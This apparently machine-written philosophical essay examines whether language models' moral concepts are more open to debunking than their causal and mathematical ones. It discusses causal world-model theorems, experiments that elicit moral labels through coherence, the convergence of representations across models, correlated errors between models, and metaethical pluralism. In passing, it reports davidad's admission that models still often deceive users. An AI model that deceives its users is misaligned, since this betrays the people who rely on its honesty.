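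Researchers could test whether a model's concept of injustice helps it predict events by suppressing its features for injustice and asking it to forecast revolts in invented societies. If the forecasts became worse, the features would have been tracking something real, but perhaps only treatment that its victims resent. A slaveholder's concept of "conditions that make slaves unruly" could pick out the same societies and predict the same revolts, even if he saw nothing bad about those societies except the revolts. So predictive success could show that a concept picks out a real pattern in society without showing that the pattern is morally wrong.

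### What causal concepts add

Causal concepts are the best case for a debunker who wants to spare science, because they help in situations that aren't in any record. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 percent of people smoke, that 15 percent of smokers and 1 percent of non-smokers get lung cancer, and that 60 percent of smokers and no non-smokers have yellow fingers. Anyone with yellow fingers is a smoker, so their risk of lung cancer is 15 percent, and the risk for everyone else is about 3 percent. A model that had learned only these correlations would predict cancer well in ordinary records.

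Now suppose that somebody dyes everyone's fingers yellow. The dye has no effect on who smokes, so the risk among people with yellow fingers becomes

P(cancer | do(yellow)) = 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.052,

or about 5 percent. The notation "do(yellow)", from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone sets the colour from outside. The correlation still gives 15 percent. To get the right answer, a model has to represent that smoking causes both the yellow fingers and the cancer, and that yellow fingers do not cause cancer.

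Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that copes well with enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model. The proof works by reading the causal model off the agent's decisions. A doctor has to guess whether an unseen patient is ill, and scores 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. We tell the doctor that the patient comes from a group in which somebody has made everyone smoke. We add that, with probability p, somebody has also given the patient the disease. If q is the risk from smoking, the patient is ill with probability

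p + (1 − p)q.

A perfect doctor switches from guessing "healthy" to guessing "ill" when this passes one half. If the switch comes at p = 0.41, then q must be about 0.15. We can repeat the test with a group whose fingers have been dyed. The switch now comes at about 0.47, the same point as if their fingers had not been dyed, so we can also infer from the doctor's decisions that yellow fingers do not cause cancer. With enough tests like these, we could reconstruct the whole network of causes and their probabilities.

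The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. Diagnosis fits this assumption, but treatment does not. Richens and Everitt expect that the result would survive without it.
- The best decision depends on how the environment works. Otherwise an agent could always do the same thing and learn nothing.
- The agent copes with every local change to every variable, and with random mixtures of such changes. A local change alters one variable without making it depend on the others.
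- The agent knows which change has happened. This makes its task easier, so whatever knowledge it needs here, it would also need if nobody told it.

The result also has exceptions, because in some finely balanced environments a variable has no effect on the expected score. If an agent is nearly perfect, we can recover an approximate model, which may lack weak causal links. When the agent's shortfall is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it. An agent that copes with fewer changes may have learned only part of the network.

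The theorem does not guarantee that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn which of two things causes the other if its training data are compatible with either direction, and that it will then fail when conditions change. Training on a fixed corpus does not require a model to cope with changed conditions, so the theorem applies to a language model only if the model does cope with them.

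### From changed conditions to new goals

A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), leaves out the changes and considers agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. It uses "world model" to mean an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. (Researchers also apply the term to video generators and learned simulators, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026).) The agent sees the whole state of a finite environment. The environment's rules don't change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

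They extract the estimate by offering the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with probability P. The robot can aim for the door to open at most 20 times in 50 pushes, or for it to open more than 20 times. Its choice shows which outcome it treats as more likely, and varying the number 20 narrows down P. If the agent can handle goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, then the error in the estimate is at most

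√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

A perfect agent with n = 51 yields an estimate of P within 0.1 of its true value when P = 0.5. An agent that succeeds only a quarter as often as the best possible one yields the same accuracy with n = 201. Agents that pursue only immediate results need no world model, because they can choose the best action without estimating how likely it is to work.

Real agents do well at some goals and very badly at others. In experiments with a small simulated environment, Richens and colleagues still recovered accurate estimates from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average. Cifuentes (2026) extends the theory to agents that see only part of their surroundings or act partly at random, in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues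 (2026) prove that, for a broad class of imperfect agents, no fixed standard of performance holds for every goal, and they give guarantees for particular transitions instead. Where an agent's choices about one transition are perfect, their bound for n = 51 is about 0.01. Elsewhere, an agent may succeed while being completely wrong about irrelevant matters.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi 2026) replaces the requirement that an agent be competent at every goal with the requirement that it be competent on average. To perform well by this standard, an agent must learn what would happen if somebody intervened, but it need not learn what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether a certain smoker would have stayed healthy had she never smoked.

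### Parrots that recite causes

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, deny that language models have causal knowledge of this kind. People write down causal facts, so a corpus contains correlations between sentences about causes. A model trained on many statements that smoking causes cancer can correctly answer "Does smoking cause cancer?" by reciting them. They conjecture that language models rely on such correlations whenever they succeed at causal inference. Their tests suggested that the models of the time were poor even at reciting causal facts.

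The objection is compatible with the theorems. A model that only parrots its training data would do badly in new conditions, and the theorems cover only agents that do well. So we have to look at how models perform on cases they can't have memorized. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment on a model trained to predict legal moves in Othello. When researchers altered its internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to match, even for positions outside the training data. Vafa and colleagues got less encouraging results with Othello, which suggest that this success may not extend to other uses of the same knowledge.

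OpenAI's protein designs are more recent evidence from a far stronger model. Making a new protein is an intervention, and the model had no record of the result to repeat, so the designs that bound are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can only repeat what they were trained on. They don't show that the model has a full causal model of binding, because a model can recognise a good shape without representing why it works.

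The parrot objection also gives the debunker only limited help. If an AI merely recites that smoking causes cancer, its causal concept is still trustworthy, because the researchers whose sentences it recites tested the claim. The difference between "cause" and "wrong" would then lie entirely in what the writers did. If the AI has a causal model of its own, the debunker can point to a difference in the AI itself, since competent action requires the concept "cause" but may not require "wrong".

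### Whether competence could require moral facts

No theorem of this kind requires an agent to represent moral facts, but an agent may need to represent people's attitudes. *MetaMind* (2026) asserts that reliable prediction among several agents requires inferring their hidden goals and beliefs. Such prediction plausibly requires inferring their moral attitudes too. An agent that has to predict strikes at a factory will do badly if it cannot tell what the workers think is unfair.

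To extend Richens and Everitt's result to moral facts, we would need to treat wrongness as another variable in the factory. They change one variable at a time and observe the agent's decisions. We can change the workers' opinions without changing their pay, for instance by giving them a persuasive newspaper. But we cannot change whether their treatment is wrong while leaving everything else as it is, because moral facts supervene on the other facts. The agent therefore never has to adapt to a change in wrongness alone, so its success cannot show that it represents wrongness as well as pay, danger and opinion.

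The same obstacle arises for mathematics. Nobody can make 13 divisible by 4 and observe the effect on cicadas with 13-year life cycles. An agent that predicts well has to get its probabilities right, and it may use something like arithmetic to do so, but the theorems do not require it to represent numbers as objects. The theorems support a model's concepts of mass and cause much more directly than they support its concept of wrongness or the axiom of choice.

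Nayebi observes that no theorem can force an agent to distinguish states that "are never tested by the goals". Developers might try to get around this by scoring an agent on whether it acts rightly. If the score depended on moral facts, a high score would require the agent to tell right from wrong. But developers would first have to know which acts are wrong, as they would to write a program that checks for wrongness.

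The situation is different if wrongness is itself a natural property, as moral naturalists believe. For example, if wrongness were the property of causing needless suffering, a factory owner could increase or reduce it, and an agent might have to track it to predict illness or revolt. A theorem could then show that competent agents represent this property, but not that this property is wrongness.

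## Agreement and coherence as the difference

Every large corpus has gaps and mistakes, but a model might be able to repair some of them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a reason to expect this in 2024. He said that "all the true things are connected in the world", whereas lies do not fit in with the rest. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, argues that this hope is reasonable for subjects such as geography but much less so for ethics. A debunker could use his argument to separate morality from mathematics and science. Learning from text would do limited harm to a concept if the model could catch the writers' mistakes, and perhaps it can't do this in morality.

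### Truths that support one another

Queloz calls truths systematic if they are both consistent and coherent. Consistent truths do not contradict one another. Coherent truths also support one another, so that someone who knows enough of them can infer the ones that are missing. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in which a noughts-and-crosses grid contains a single x, in the middle of the left-hand column. Seven things are true of it:

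1. There is exactly one x.
2. It is not in the first row.
3. It is not in the third row.
4. It is not in the second column.
5. It is not in the third column.
6. It is not on a diagonal.
7. It is not in the square where the third column meets the second row.

If we delete the fifth statement, we can recover it from the first, second, third and seventh. The x must be in the second row, and the seventh statement rules out the square where that row meets the third column.

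The same thing works on a larger scale. Suppose a corpus compares each of ten cities with the next one to the east. From those nine comparisons, a model could work out the other 36. It could also catch some mistakes, such as a text that puts Prague west of Lisbon when other texts put Lisbon west of Paris and Paris west of Prague. But if every text swapped the same two neighbouring cities, the list would still be consistent, so the model could not detect the error, much as training failed to filter out Krestnikov's consistent false rules of algebra.

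Queloz recognises this limit. Witnesses who collude may tell a detective a coherent story, which the detective can discredit only when it contradicts something established independently. He suggests that developers could give extra weight to certain reliable sources. He also doubts that current training makes much use of coherence, since the loss rewards it only when the coherent continuation is also the likely one. His argument is about how much coherence could help a model in principle.

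### Why values might not fit together

Suppose a friend asks whether the novel they spent six years writing is any good, and it isn't. Honesty and kindness call for different answers. Value pluralists, such as the philosophers Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, think that these are distinct values, that conflicts between such values are sometimes unavoidable, and that no common unit or fixed ranking settles them. Queloz infers that truths about values may not form a single system.

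A conflict between values also differs from a conflict between factual claims. If one atlas puts Paris west of Prague and another puts it east, one of them is wrong, and readers should trust neither until they know which. When honesty and kindness conflict, neither has to be mistaken. Someone who tells a friend a hurtful truth may still regret hurting her, because kindness did count against telling her. Developers who removed such conflicts from a corpus to make it consistent would therefore give the model a worse picture of ethics. Even with a hundred examples of people weighing honesty against kindness, the model might not be able to infer what to do in the next case.

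Queloz's conclusion depends on pluralism, which many philosophers reject. Utilitarians hold that only well-being or something like it ultimately matters, so every moral conflict can be settled on a single scale. Kantians hold that duties never truly conflict, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. On either view, moral truths could be as systematic as geographical ones.

A moral realist can also accept pluralism and reply that moral claims still constrain one another. "Honesty counts in favour of telling her" does not contradict "kindness counts against it". And if it is wrong to shut a kitten in a box just to hear it cry, it is wrong to do the same to a puppy that suffers as much, unless some other difference between the cases matters. People have used this kind of inference to correct moral errors. A slaveholder who believed that workers were entitled to their wages had to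 name a relevant difference between those workers and the people he enslaved, and there was none. If pluralism is true, we have no general method for reaching verdicts when values conflict, but we can still make inferences like these.

The proposal also fails to separate morality neatly from the other subjects. If the axiom of choice were missing from the corpus, a model could not infer it from the other axioms, and no one could infer a baker's house number in 1890 from the rest of history. "Cruelty is wrong" is connected to far more claims, such as judgements about torture, bullying and neglect. Besides, Queloz asks how easily a model could learn truths about values, which assumes that such truths exist. He notes that the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell considers a lack of system fully compatible with realism.

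### Recovering moral labels from coherence

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested how far coherence can take a model in ethics. They used Internal Coherence Maximization, an algorithm that other researchers had introduced in 2025. It gives a base model a set of claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and searches for the best way of labelling them true or false. The search starts from a few random labels, then adds and revises labels to raise a score:

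score = Σ ln p(label | claim, all the other labels) − penalty for contradictions

The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the rest. The penalty applies if, for example, the labels imply both that A is better than B and that B is better than A. The researchers used human labels only to grade the result of the search.

They tested four open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. On 2,024 items from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgements, the method's labels were at least 81 percent accurate for every model. This beat the base models' direct answers, and also the answers of chat versions to which the researchers had shown many human-labelled examples. It matched or exceeded the accuracy of models fine-tuned on human labels. The second benchmark, ETHICS, has separate categories for different kinds of moral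 judgement. The researchers used 1,024 items from each of four categories, with these results for the smaller Llama model:

| Category | Direct answers | Labels found by coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday morality | 65% | 86% |
| Duties and justice | about 58% | about 80% |
| Utilitarian comparisons | 52% | 60% |

Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model rose from 67 to 96 percent on everyday morality. On ETHICS, models fine-tuned on human labels still did better than the search alone. In a third test, models had to affirm human rights for 213 social groups. Base models failed on 12.0 percent of the statements, chat models on 9.9 percent, and the coherence method on 4.1 percent.

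These results are evidence that coherence helps in learning morality. People's judgements about everyday acts fit together well enough for a model to recover most of them without seeing any correct labels. But the benchmarks contain few of the cases that worry pluralists. ETHICS excludes ambiguous items and keeps those on which annotators largely agreed, for example by four votes to one. The low utilitarian scores probably aren't evidence about systematicity, even though utilitarianism promises the most systematic moral theory. One item asks whether an afternoon of hide-and-seek is more pleasant when a little brother giggles throughout or when he naps afterwards without whining, which is partly a matter of taste.

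The accuracy figures measure agreement with people, and the Norm Bank's makers present it as a record of participants' views, not as a standard of right and wrong. Judgements collected from a slaveholding society might be just as consistent, and the same method could then recover the view that slavery is acceptable. Consistency alone would not even favour the participants' labels over their exact opposites. The model presumably picks the participants' labels because it has learned how people use words like "wrong". Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that base models have latent moral reasoning abilities, but their experiment gives better evidence that human moral talk has a structure and that models learn it.

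### Whether different models find the same concepts

If very different models arrived at the same concept of wrongness, that might suggest that wrongness exists independently of the models. The AI researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a general reason to expect shared concepts. An abstraction in this sense is a summary that keeps what matters for predicting distant things and drops the rest. To predict a planet's orbit, for instance, an astronomer can treat the star as a point with a mass and ignore its churning gas. The hypothesis is that many kinds of mind would settle on the same summaries, because the world determines which ones work. Wentworth thinks most of the things people care about are probably natural abstractions. He is less sure about human values themselves, because they can differ so much between cultures.

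The related Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Minyoung Huh and colleagues in 2024, holds that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learns from pictures and another from text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that the usual measurements exaggerate this convergence. Larger models have more internal dimensions, which makes even unrelated representations look similar on some measures. They also have more layers, and researchers often report only the best match between any two layers, so larger models have more chances to match by coincidence. Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffled the data so that pictures no longer corresponded to their captions, measured the similarity that remained, and used it as the zero point.

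After the correction, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. Models still agreed on which items were close neighbours, though not on the distances between them. Researchers can measure this agreement by listing each item's ten nearest neighbours in both models and counting the overlap. With 1,001 items, each item has 1,000 possible neighbours, so unrelated models of any size would share 1 percent of their ten. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast is not simply between local and global structure. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, likewise trace the conflicting results to different criteria of agreement. They also found that, for independently trained models, the training procedure and objective determine which criteria the models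 reliably meet. Some of the agreement may therefore come from how people train models and not from the world.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure is not enough to show that models represent reality. On a more modest reading of the hypothesis, models converge on whatever generates their observations, which for a language model is people writing. Reblitz-Richardson found that the directions for different moral concerns stand in similar relations to one another across two model designs, and from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. But models trained on similar text could agree in this way because they learned the same human opinions.

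### A dispute about goodness

In 2026 the AI safety researcher known as davidad defended a bolder view in *Dialogue*, a written conversation with an interlocutor called Gabriel. He thinks that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models grasped a natural abstraction of what it is to be good and stopped merely mirroring human values. He thinks this happened because the most efficient way to become capable is to learn nearly all human concepts and correct them by finding more coherent explanations. This is close to Amodei's hope, applied to ethics.

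Gabriel denies that humans or models have discovered any such abstraction. In his view, human morality works only in situations close to familiar experience, and models can learn people's understanding of goodness more easily than goodness itself. He also complains that models contradict themselves from prompt to prompt, which fits the shifts researchers have measured when they reworded or translated moral questions.

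Their deeper disagreement is about coherence. davidad thinks that explanations that support one another can ground a belief. Gabriel thinks that people go wrong within a few steps unless they tie each step to something they can check. davidad compares morality to calculating integrals, a simple idea that takes many separate tricks to apply. Gabriel answers that we should then have known solutions to whole classes of moral problems. davidad replies that people could work out the area of a circle many centuries before anyone formalised the integral, and suggests that the rule of law and concern for animals are early successes of the same kind. The analogy supports Gabriel's view more, because people could check the area of a circle by measuring one.

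Gabriel says he would count it as progress if people reliably solved coordination problems, or settled questions such as euthanasia and prison, provided that models had not simply taken over everyone's thinking. davidad predicts that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will have dissolved by 2032. The evidence he has now is weaker. He says that question-and-answer tests do not capture the abstraction at all, and that he regained confidence in it by talking to models. He admits that this should make some people suspicious, and that models still often deceive users. Gabriel replies that long conversations with a model also train the person. If so, the person's agreement with the model is weaker evidence than it seems.

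### Witnesses with a common source

The value of agreement depends on where the witnesses got their information. Suppose a question has two possible answers and we start with even odds. Two independent witnesses, each right 80 percent of the time, give the same answer. The probability that they are right is

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.94.

If the second witness copied the first, they would have agreed whatever the truth was, so the figure stays at 0.80. We often don't know whether witnesses copied each other. In the table, either all of them repeated one source that is right 80 percent of the time, or all of them were independent.

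| Chance of a common source | Probability of being right if two agree | If ten agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94% | over 99.99% |
| 10% | 92% | 90% |
| 50% | 86% | 82% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

If witnesses can copy one another, agreement among ten can be weaker evidence than agreement among two. Ten independent witnesses who are each right about 80 percent of the time would all give the right answer only about 11 percent of the time, so when all ten agree, we should suspect a common source.

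Language models are far from independent of one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected from random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar result for 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were later known. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests that overlapping training text, similar designs and similar training on human feedback contribute to this. Some wrong answers are also tempting enough that independent models would choose them too. Still, these findings give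 no reason to expect that stronger models will be more independent.

So if ten models agree that cruelty is wrong, this adds little to the evidence from one model. Their agreement that 7 + 5 = 12 adds just as little, and our confidence in the sum comes from using calculators and counting pebbles. Agreement between models therefore doesn't distinguish arithmetic from ethics.

A model trained on different text would provide better evidence. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text published before 1931, and a twin with the same design trained on modern web pages. The two performed similarly on numeracy and basic language understanding, though talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) compares moral verdicts from talkie and gpt-5.5, a modern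 OpenAI model, on twelve questions adapted from opinion surveys. Many people today would reject some of talkie's verdicts, such as that hitting a misbehaving child is justifiable and that marriages between people of different races would be unsuccessful.

Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose contested questions, and none of their examples is about whether cruelty is wrong. Also, gpt-5.5 differs from talkie in much more than the date of its text. A debunker therefore can't use their results to show that arithmetic survives a change of corpus while morality doesn't. A fair comparison would also include disputed science. A model trained only on text up to 1930 would be unreliable on whether smoking causes lung cancer, because the decisive studies came later.

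### Convergence among people

In 2016 Michael Huemer made an argument from agreement among humans. He pointed out that over several centuries, people in very different societies had turned against slavery, torture and aggressive war, and towards democracy and equal rights for women. These changes fit together and mostly run in one direction. Huemer thinks the best explanation is that people have gradually come to recognise objective moral truths, and that reformers saw them first and then influenced everyone else.

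The problem of the common source arises here too, since societies trade with, conquer and imitate one another. *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* (Cofnas 2020) also offers an explanation of the convergence that doesn't rely on moral truths. Many people adopt liberal values out of self-interest, and richer societies are better at suppressing violence and make it easier to empathise with strangers. Cofnas concludes that the convergence by itself supports neither realism nor its denial. If he is right, agreement among models that learned from the writings of these societies can't support realism either.

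A realist could answer that empathy is one way people find out what is wrong. Someone who comes to feel for strangers learns how much they suffer, and their suffering may be what makes it wrong to treat them cruelly. Cofnas replies that beliefs based on empathy are also open to evolutionary debunking. Huemer's argument therefore can't defeat evolutionary debunking on its own, because the realist must first show that empathy leads people towards moral truths.

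## How the answer depends on what moral and mathematical claims are about

Whether empathy leads people towards moral truths depends partly on what those truths are about. If the wrongness of cruelty consists in the suffering it causes, then people who notice the suffering have also noticed the wrongness, and a model can learn about it from their writing, just as it learns that smoking causes cancer. If wrongness is a further property that has no effects, then nobody has detected it by feeling sorry for a victim. Philosophers disagree just as deeply about what mathematical claims describe, so how morality compares with mathematics depends on which account of each is correct.

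### Wrongness as a natural property

Moral naturalists are realists who think moral facts are the kind of facts scientists study. Peter Railton's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, starts with what is good for one person. Lonnie, a traveller, feels terrible but doesn't know it is because he is dehydrated. A fully informed version of Lonnie would choose to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him. This depends on his body and circumstances, not on anyone's opinion. Railton then defines moral goodness in terms of what is good for people in this sense. Richard Boyd and the other Cornell realists compare goodness with health.

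On views like these, an evolutionary explanation can support moral beliefs. David Copp points out that if being good just is promoting social cooperation, and evolution led people to call things good only when they promoted it, then evolution led people to the truth. The same would be true of a model, because it learns from writers who see which practices help people cooperate and which hinder them. The model could still get goodness wrong, as the orbit models got gravity wrong, but a debunking argument would discredit both its moral concepts and its empirical ones, such as health, or neither.

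A model might track some natural property perfectly and still be mistaken about wrongness, because "wrong" does not refer to that property. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that whatever natural property a thing has, we can still sensibly ask whether the thing is good. Naturalists reply that people could once sensibly ask whether water is H₂O, even though it is. Laskowski suggests in *Resisting Reductive Realism* that the way concepts like "good" work in the mind explains why philosophers find it incredible that goodness could be a natural property. This explanation is compatible with goodness being a natural property.

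Cornell realists borrow a theory from Hilary Putnam to say which property "wrong" refers to. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, whose rivers contain a clear, tasteless liquid that is not H₂O. Its inhabitants call the liquid "water", and their word refers to that liquid because the liquid causes them to use the word. On this theory, "wrong" refers to whatever property regulates people's use of the word.

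Suppose one society applies "wrong" to acts that cause suffering, and another applies it to acts that break certain rules, including a rule against lying. A model trained on the first society's writings classifies a lie that spares somebody pain as acceptable, and a model trained on the second's classifies it as wrong. If Putnam's theory applies to moral words, both models are right, because their words refer to different properties. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, who devised a case of this kind in the early 1990s, think the two societies plainly disagree. If so, their words mean the same thing, and at least one of the models has learned to track the wrong property. Real corpora mix writers of both kinds, as if half of humanity had used "water" for the liquid in rivers and the other half for alcohol. Chemists could not then have found out what water is by analysing samples.

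Frank Jackson instead starts from the commonplaces that people accept about morality, such as that wrong actions ought to be discouraged and that virtuous people tend to avoid them. He replaces each moral word with a blank and identifies wrongness with whatever property fits its place in the whole pattern. This suits language models well, because a corpus is full of such commonplaces and the relations between them. But Clarke-Doane points out in *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation* that on Jackson's view two parties to a dispute about fairness can both be right, each about a different property. A model could learn one society's pattern perfectly without learning whether to prefer it to another's.

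### Moral facts without effects

Non-naturalists think that moral facts differ in kind from the facts scientists study, and many of them accept that moral facts have no effects. The closest parallel to ethics is then pure mathematics rather than physics, provided that mathematics describes abstract objects that exist independently of us, as platonists think.

Hartry Field, developing an argument that Paul Benacerraf published in 1973, asked platonists to explain why mathematicians' beliefs are so reliable. As Clarke-Doane stresses, platonists may assume in their answer that the beliefs are true and that people have good reasons for them, since Field was not asking them to convince a sceptic. We can explain the reliability of eyesight in this way, using facts about light, retinas and natural selection. That explanation would not persuade somebody who suspects that we are brains in vats, but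 it shows how sight could be reliable. Platonists have no similar explanation for beliefs about numbers, nor do non-naturalists for beliefs about wrongness.

Training does not fill either gap. We can explain how a model comes to agree with mathematicians about sets, but not how the mathematicians came to have accurate beliefs about them. On this pair of views, the debunking argument applies equally to a model's moral and mathematical concepts, but not to its empirical concepts.

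Berry, in *(Probably) Not Companions in Guilt*, thinks mathematical knowledge can be defended against debunking. Structuralists hope to explain it as a form of logical knowledge, and Berry sees no equally promising approach for moral realism. How much this helps depends on whether our reliability about logic is easier to explain than our reliability about mathematics. Clarke-Doane thinks realists about logic also face Field's challenge to explain our reliability.

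### Attitudes as the facts to be learned

Street avoids her own debunking argument by holding that moral truth depends on people's attitudes, a view known as constructivism. Dale and Saad explain this by comparing morality with etiquette. The fact that other customs might have developed doesn't debunk etiquette, because people's attitudes decide what is polite. If a model learns from its corpus that guests should wait for the host before eating, it has learned a fact about etiquette. If wrongness also depends on people's attitudes, a model that matches what people write may thereby match the moral facts. Its moral concepts would then be less open to debunking than its concept of a set, if sets are abstract objects.

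Dale and Saad doubt that constructivism avoids the debunking argument so easily. On the simple version they consider, the moral facts are the attitudes that would survive reflection with full information, rather than those people happen to have. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up this belief after reflecting on certain facts about human evolution. The belief is then false, even though attitudes determine moral truth. A model trained on what people write would learn the attitude they have now, since nobody has yet written down the results of fully informed reflection.

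Constructivism is also a theory about morality, and its supporters don't usually think its truth depends on attitudes. If evolution could have misled people about right and wrong, it could also have misled them about whether constructivism is true. Constructivists who want to say that whole societies have made moral mistakes face a further difficulty, because the more they separate moral facts from current attitudes, the more they have to explain how anyone knows those facts. Dale and Saad also warn that making AI systems easier to align is not a reason to accept constructivism. Realism could be true even if it made alignment hopeless.

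### One universe of sets, many, or none

According to the most familiar kind of platonism, there is a single universe of sets, in which the axiom of choice is either true or false. Suppose one model learns set theory from mathematicians who accept the axiom and another from mathematicians who deny it. At most one of the models is right about the axiom, and training does not favour that model.

Pluralists about mathematics think that both models could be right. In Euclid's geometry, exactly one line through a point outside a given line runs parallel to it, while in other geometries there are many such lines or none. Hardly anyone now thinks that only one of these geometries is true as pure mathematics, because they describe different kinds of space. Pluralists say the same of set theory. They think there are sets, which obey the axiom of choice, and also "shmets", which are like sets but do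 not obey it. Roughly stated, their view is that every consistent theory is true of some structure. If so, Field's challenge is much easier to meet, because mathematicians who had accepted different axioms would have been right about something else.

Clarke-Doane's pluralism excludes theories that are wrong about ordinary arithmetic, a restriction that Smith spells out in *Safety and Pluralism in Mathematics*. For example, one can add to the standard axioms for whole numbers the statement that those axioms lead to a contradiction. By a theorem of Gödel's, the new theory is consistent if the old one is, but it includes a false statement about what can be proved. So pluralism helps defend belief in the axiom of choice against debunking, but not belief that 1 + 1 = 2, because 1 + 1 still has only one correct answer.

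Smith doubts that pluralism fully protects even set theory. An expert might understand pluralism, reject it, deny the axiom of choice, and insist on talking about the same sets as everybody else. If we take the expert at their word, their belief about the axiom is false even if pluralism is true, and any of us might easily have become such an expert. To avoid this, the pluralist has to say that the expert is talking about something other than sets, "shmets", even though the expert denies it. Whether the claims are about sets or shmets is also a question for a model trained on the expert's papers.

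Field takes a third position, fictionalism. On this view, there are no numbers or sets, so "1 + 1 = 2" is not literally true. It is correct only in the way that "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" is correct. Field's number-free physics was meant to show that science doesn't need mathematics to be literally true. Text is an excellent source for learning what a story contains, so a debunker could fault a model's mathematics only for assuming that numbers exist, an assumption Field already rejects. The companions-in-guilt reply then loses much of its force, since it relied on our unwillingness to give up mathematical truths. We could still trust a model's sums about pebbles, because the facts about pebbles don't require numbers.

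### When the moral facts leave the decision open

If pluralism can rescue set theory, it might rescue ethics as well. In *Morality and Mathematics* (2020), Clarke-Doane argues that it can't do so in a way that would satisfy anyone:

1. Moral realists and mathematical realists both have to explain why our beliefs are reliable.
2. Pluralism offers mathematical realists an explanation, since any consistent set theory we might have accepted would have been true of some structure.
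3. Moral realists could say something similar. Besides the property we call "what we ought to do", there are many rivals, and any consistent moral theory is true of one of them.
4. Suppose that killing one person would save five. We ought₁ to kill the one, and we ought₂ not to. Both statements are true.
5. We still have to decide whether to kill the one. We can believe as many theories as we like, but we can only do one thing.

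Two mathematicians can agree to study different kinds of set, and then they have nothing left to argue about. But if two models give opposite advice about the five people, and each is right about its own kind of "ought", the person who asked still doesn't know what to do. Clarke-Doane concludes that even complete knowledge of the moral facts would not settle what to do, which is what people want those facts for. He doesn't infer that there are no moral facts.

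Ramon Das objects that mathematical pluralism also leaves open a practical question, namely which concept of set to use. Clarke-Doane agrees that it does, but replies that nobody expected mathematics alone to tell us what to do, whereas telling us what to do is the main purpose of ethics.

Eklund (2020), in *The Normative Pluriverse*, questions whether the rivals matter. He defines "ought+" so that people ought+ to do whatever they ought to do, except help someone across the street on a Thursday. This property exists, but it gives nobody a reason to withhold that help. We care about what we *ought* to do, and the existence of a similar property with a similar name doesn't change that. Eklund nevertheless thinks a more carefully stated pluralism would have serious consequences for ethics.

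According to Berry, in *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*, anyone who understands "ought" and accepts that they ought to do something already intends to do it, unless conflicted or weak-willed. Learning about an alien moral code might make them reconsider whether they ought to do it, but it would not leave them wondering whether to do what they ought. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, replies to such proposals that, if an intention settles whether to do what one ought, then a commitment has settled it rather than a fact.

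That seems a fair answer to Berry's first point, but her second is harder to dismiss. People can choose an option without thinking that it fits the facts better than the alternatives. A pluralist about ethics could therefore decide not to kill the one, act on that decision, and still use pluralism to meet the reliability challenge.

The dispute is about what moral facts can do for us and doesn't depend on how models are trained. Even if Clarke-Doane is right, the debunker gains only a limited asymmetry between moral and mathematical claims. Pluralism protects the axiom of choice, which did badly when the test was independent checking or usefulness for prediction, but it doesn't protect 1 + 1 = 2 in the same way. The debunker therefore still needs some other way to separate 1 + 1 = 2 from "cruelty is wrong".

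### Whether cruelty is wrong by definition

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think that "cruelty is wrong" is a conceptual truth, and they call such claims moral fixed points. If they are right, a model that had mastered the words "cruelty" and "wrong" would have all it needs to know that cruelty is wrong, just as it can learn from the use of "bachelor" that bachelors are unmarried. Such claims would then be best compared with definitions.

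McKay's objection about mermaids was that such a truth doesn't show that any act is cruel in the required sense. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could reply that "cruel" is purely descriptive, meaning something like "causing pain for fun", and that we can see people do this. McKay answers that a descriptive concept would then have to imply a moral one without containing anything moral, and he doubts anyone will show how it could.

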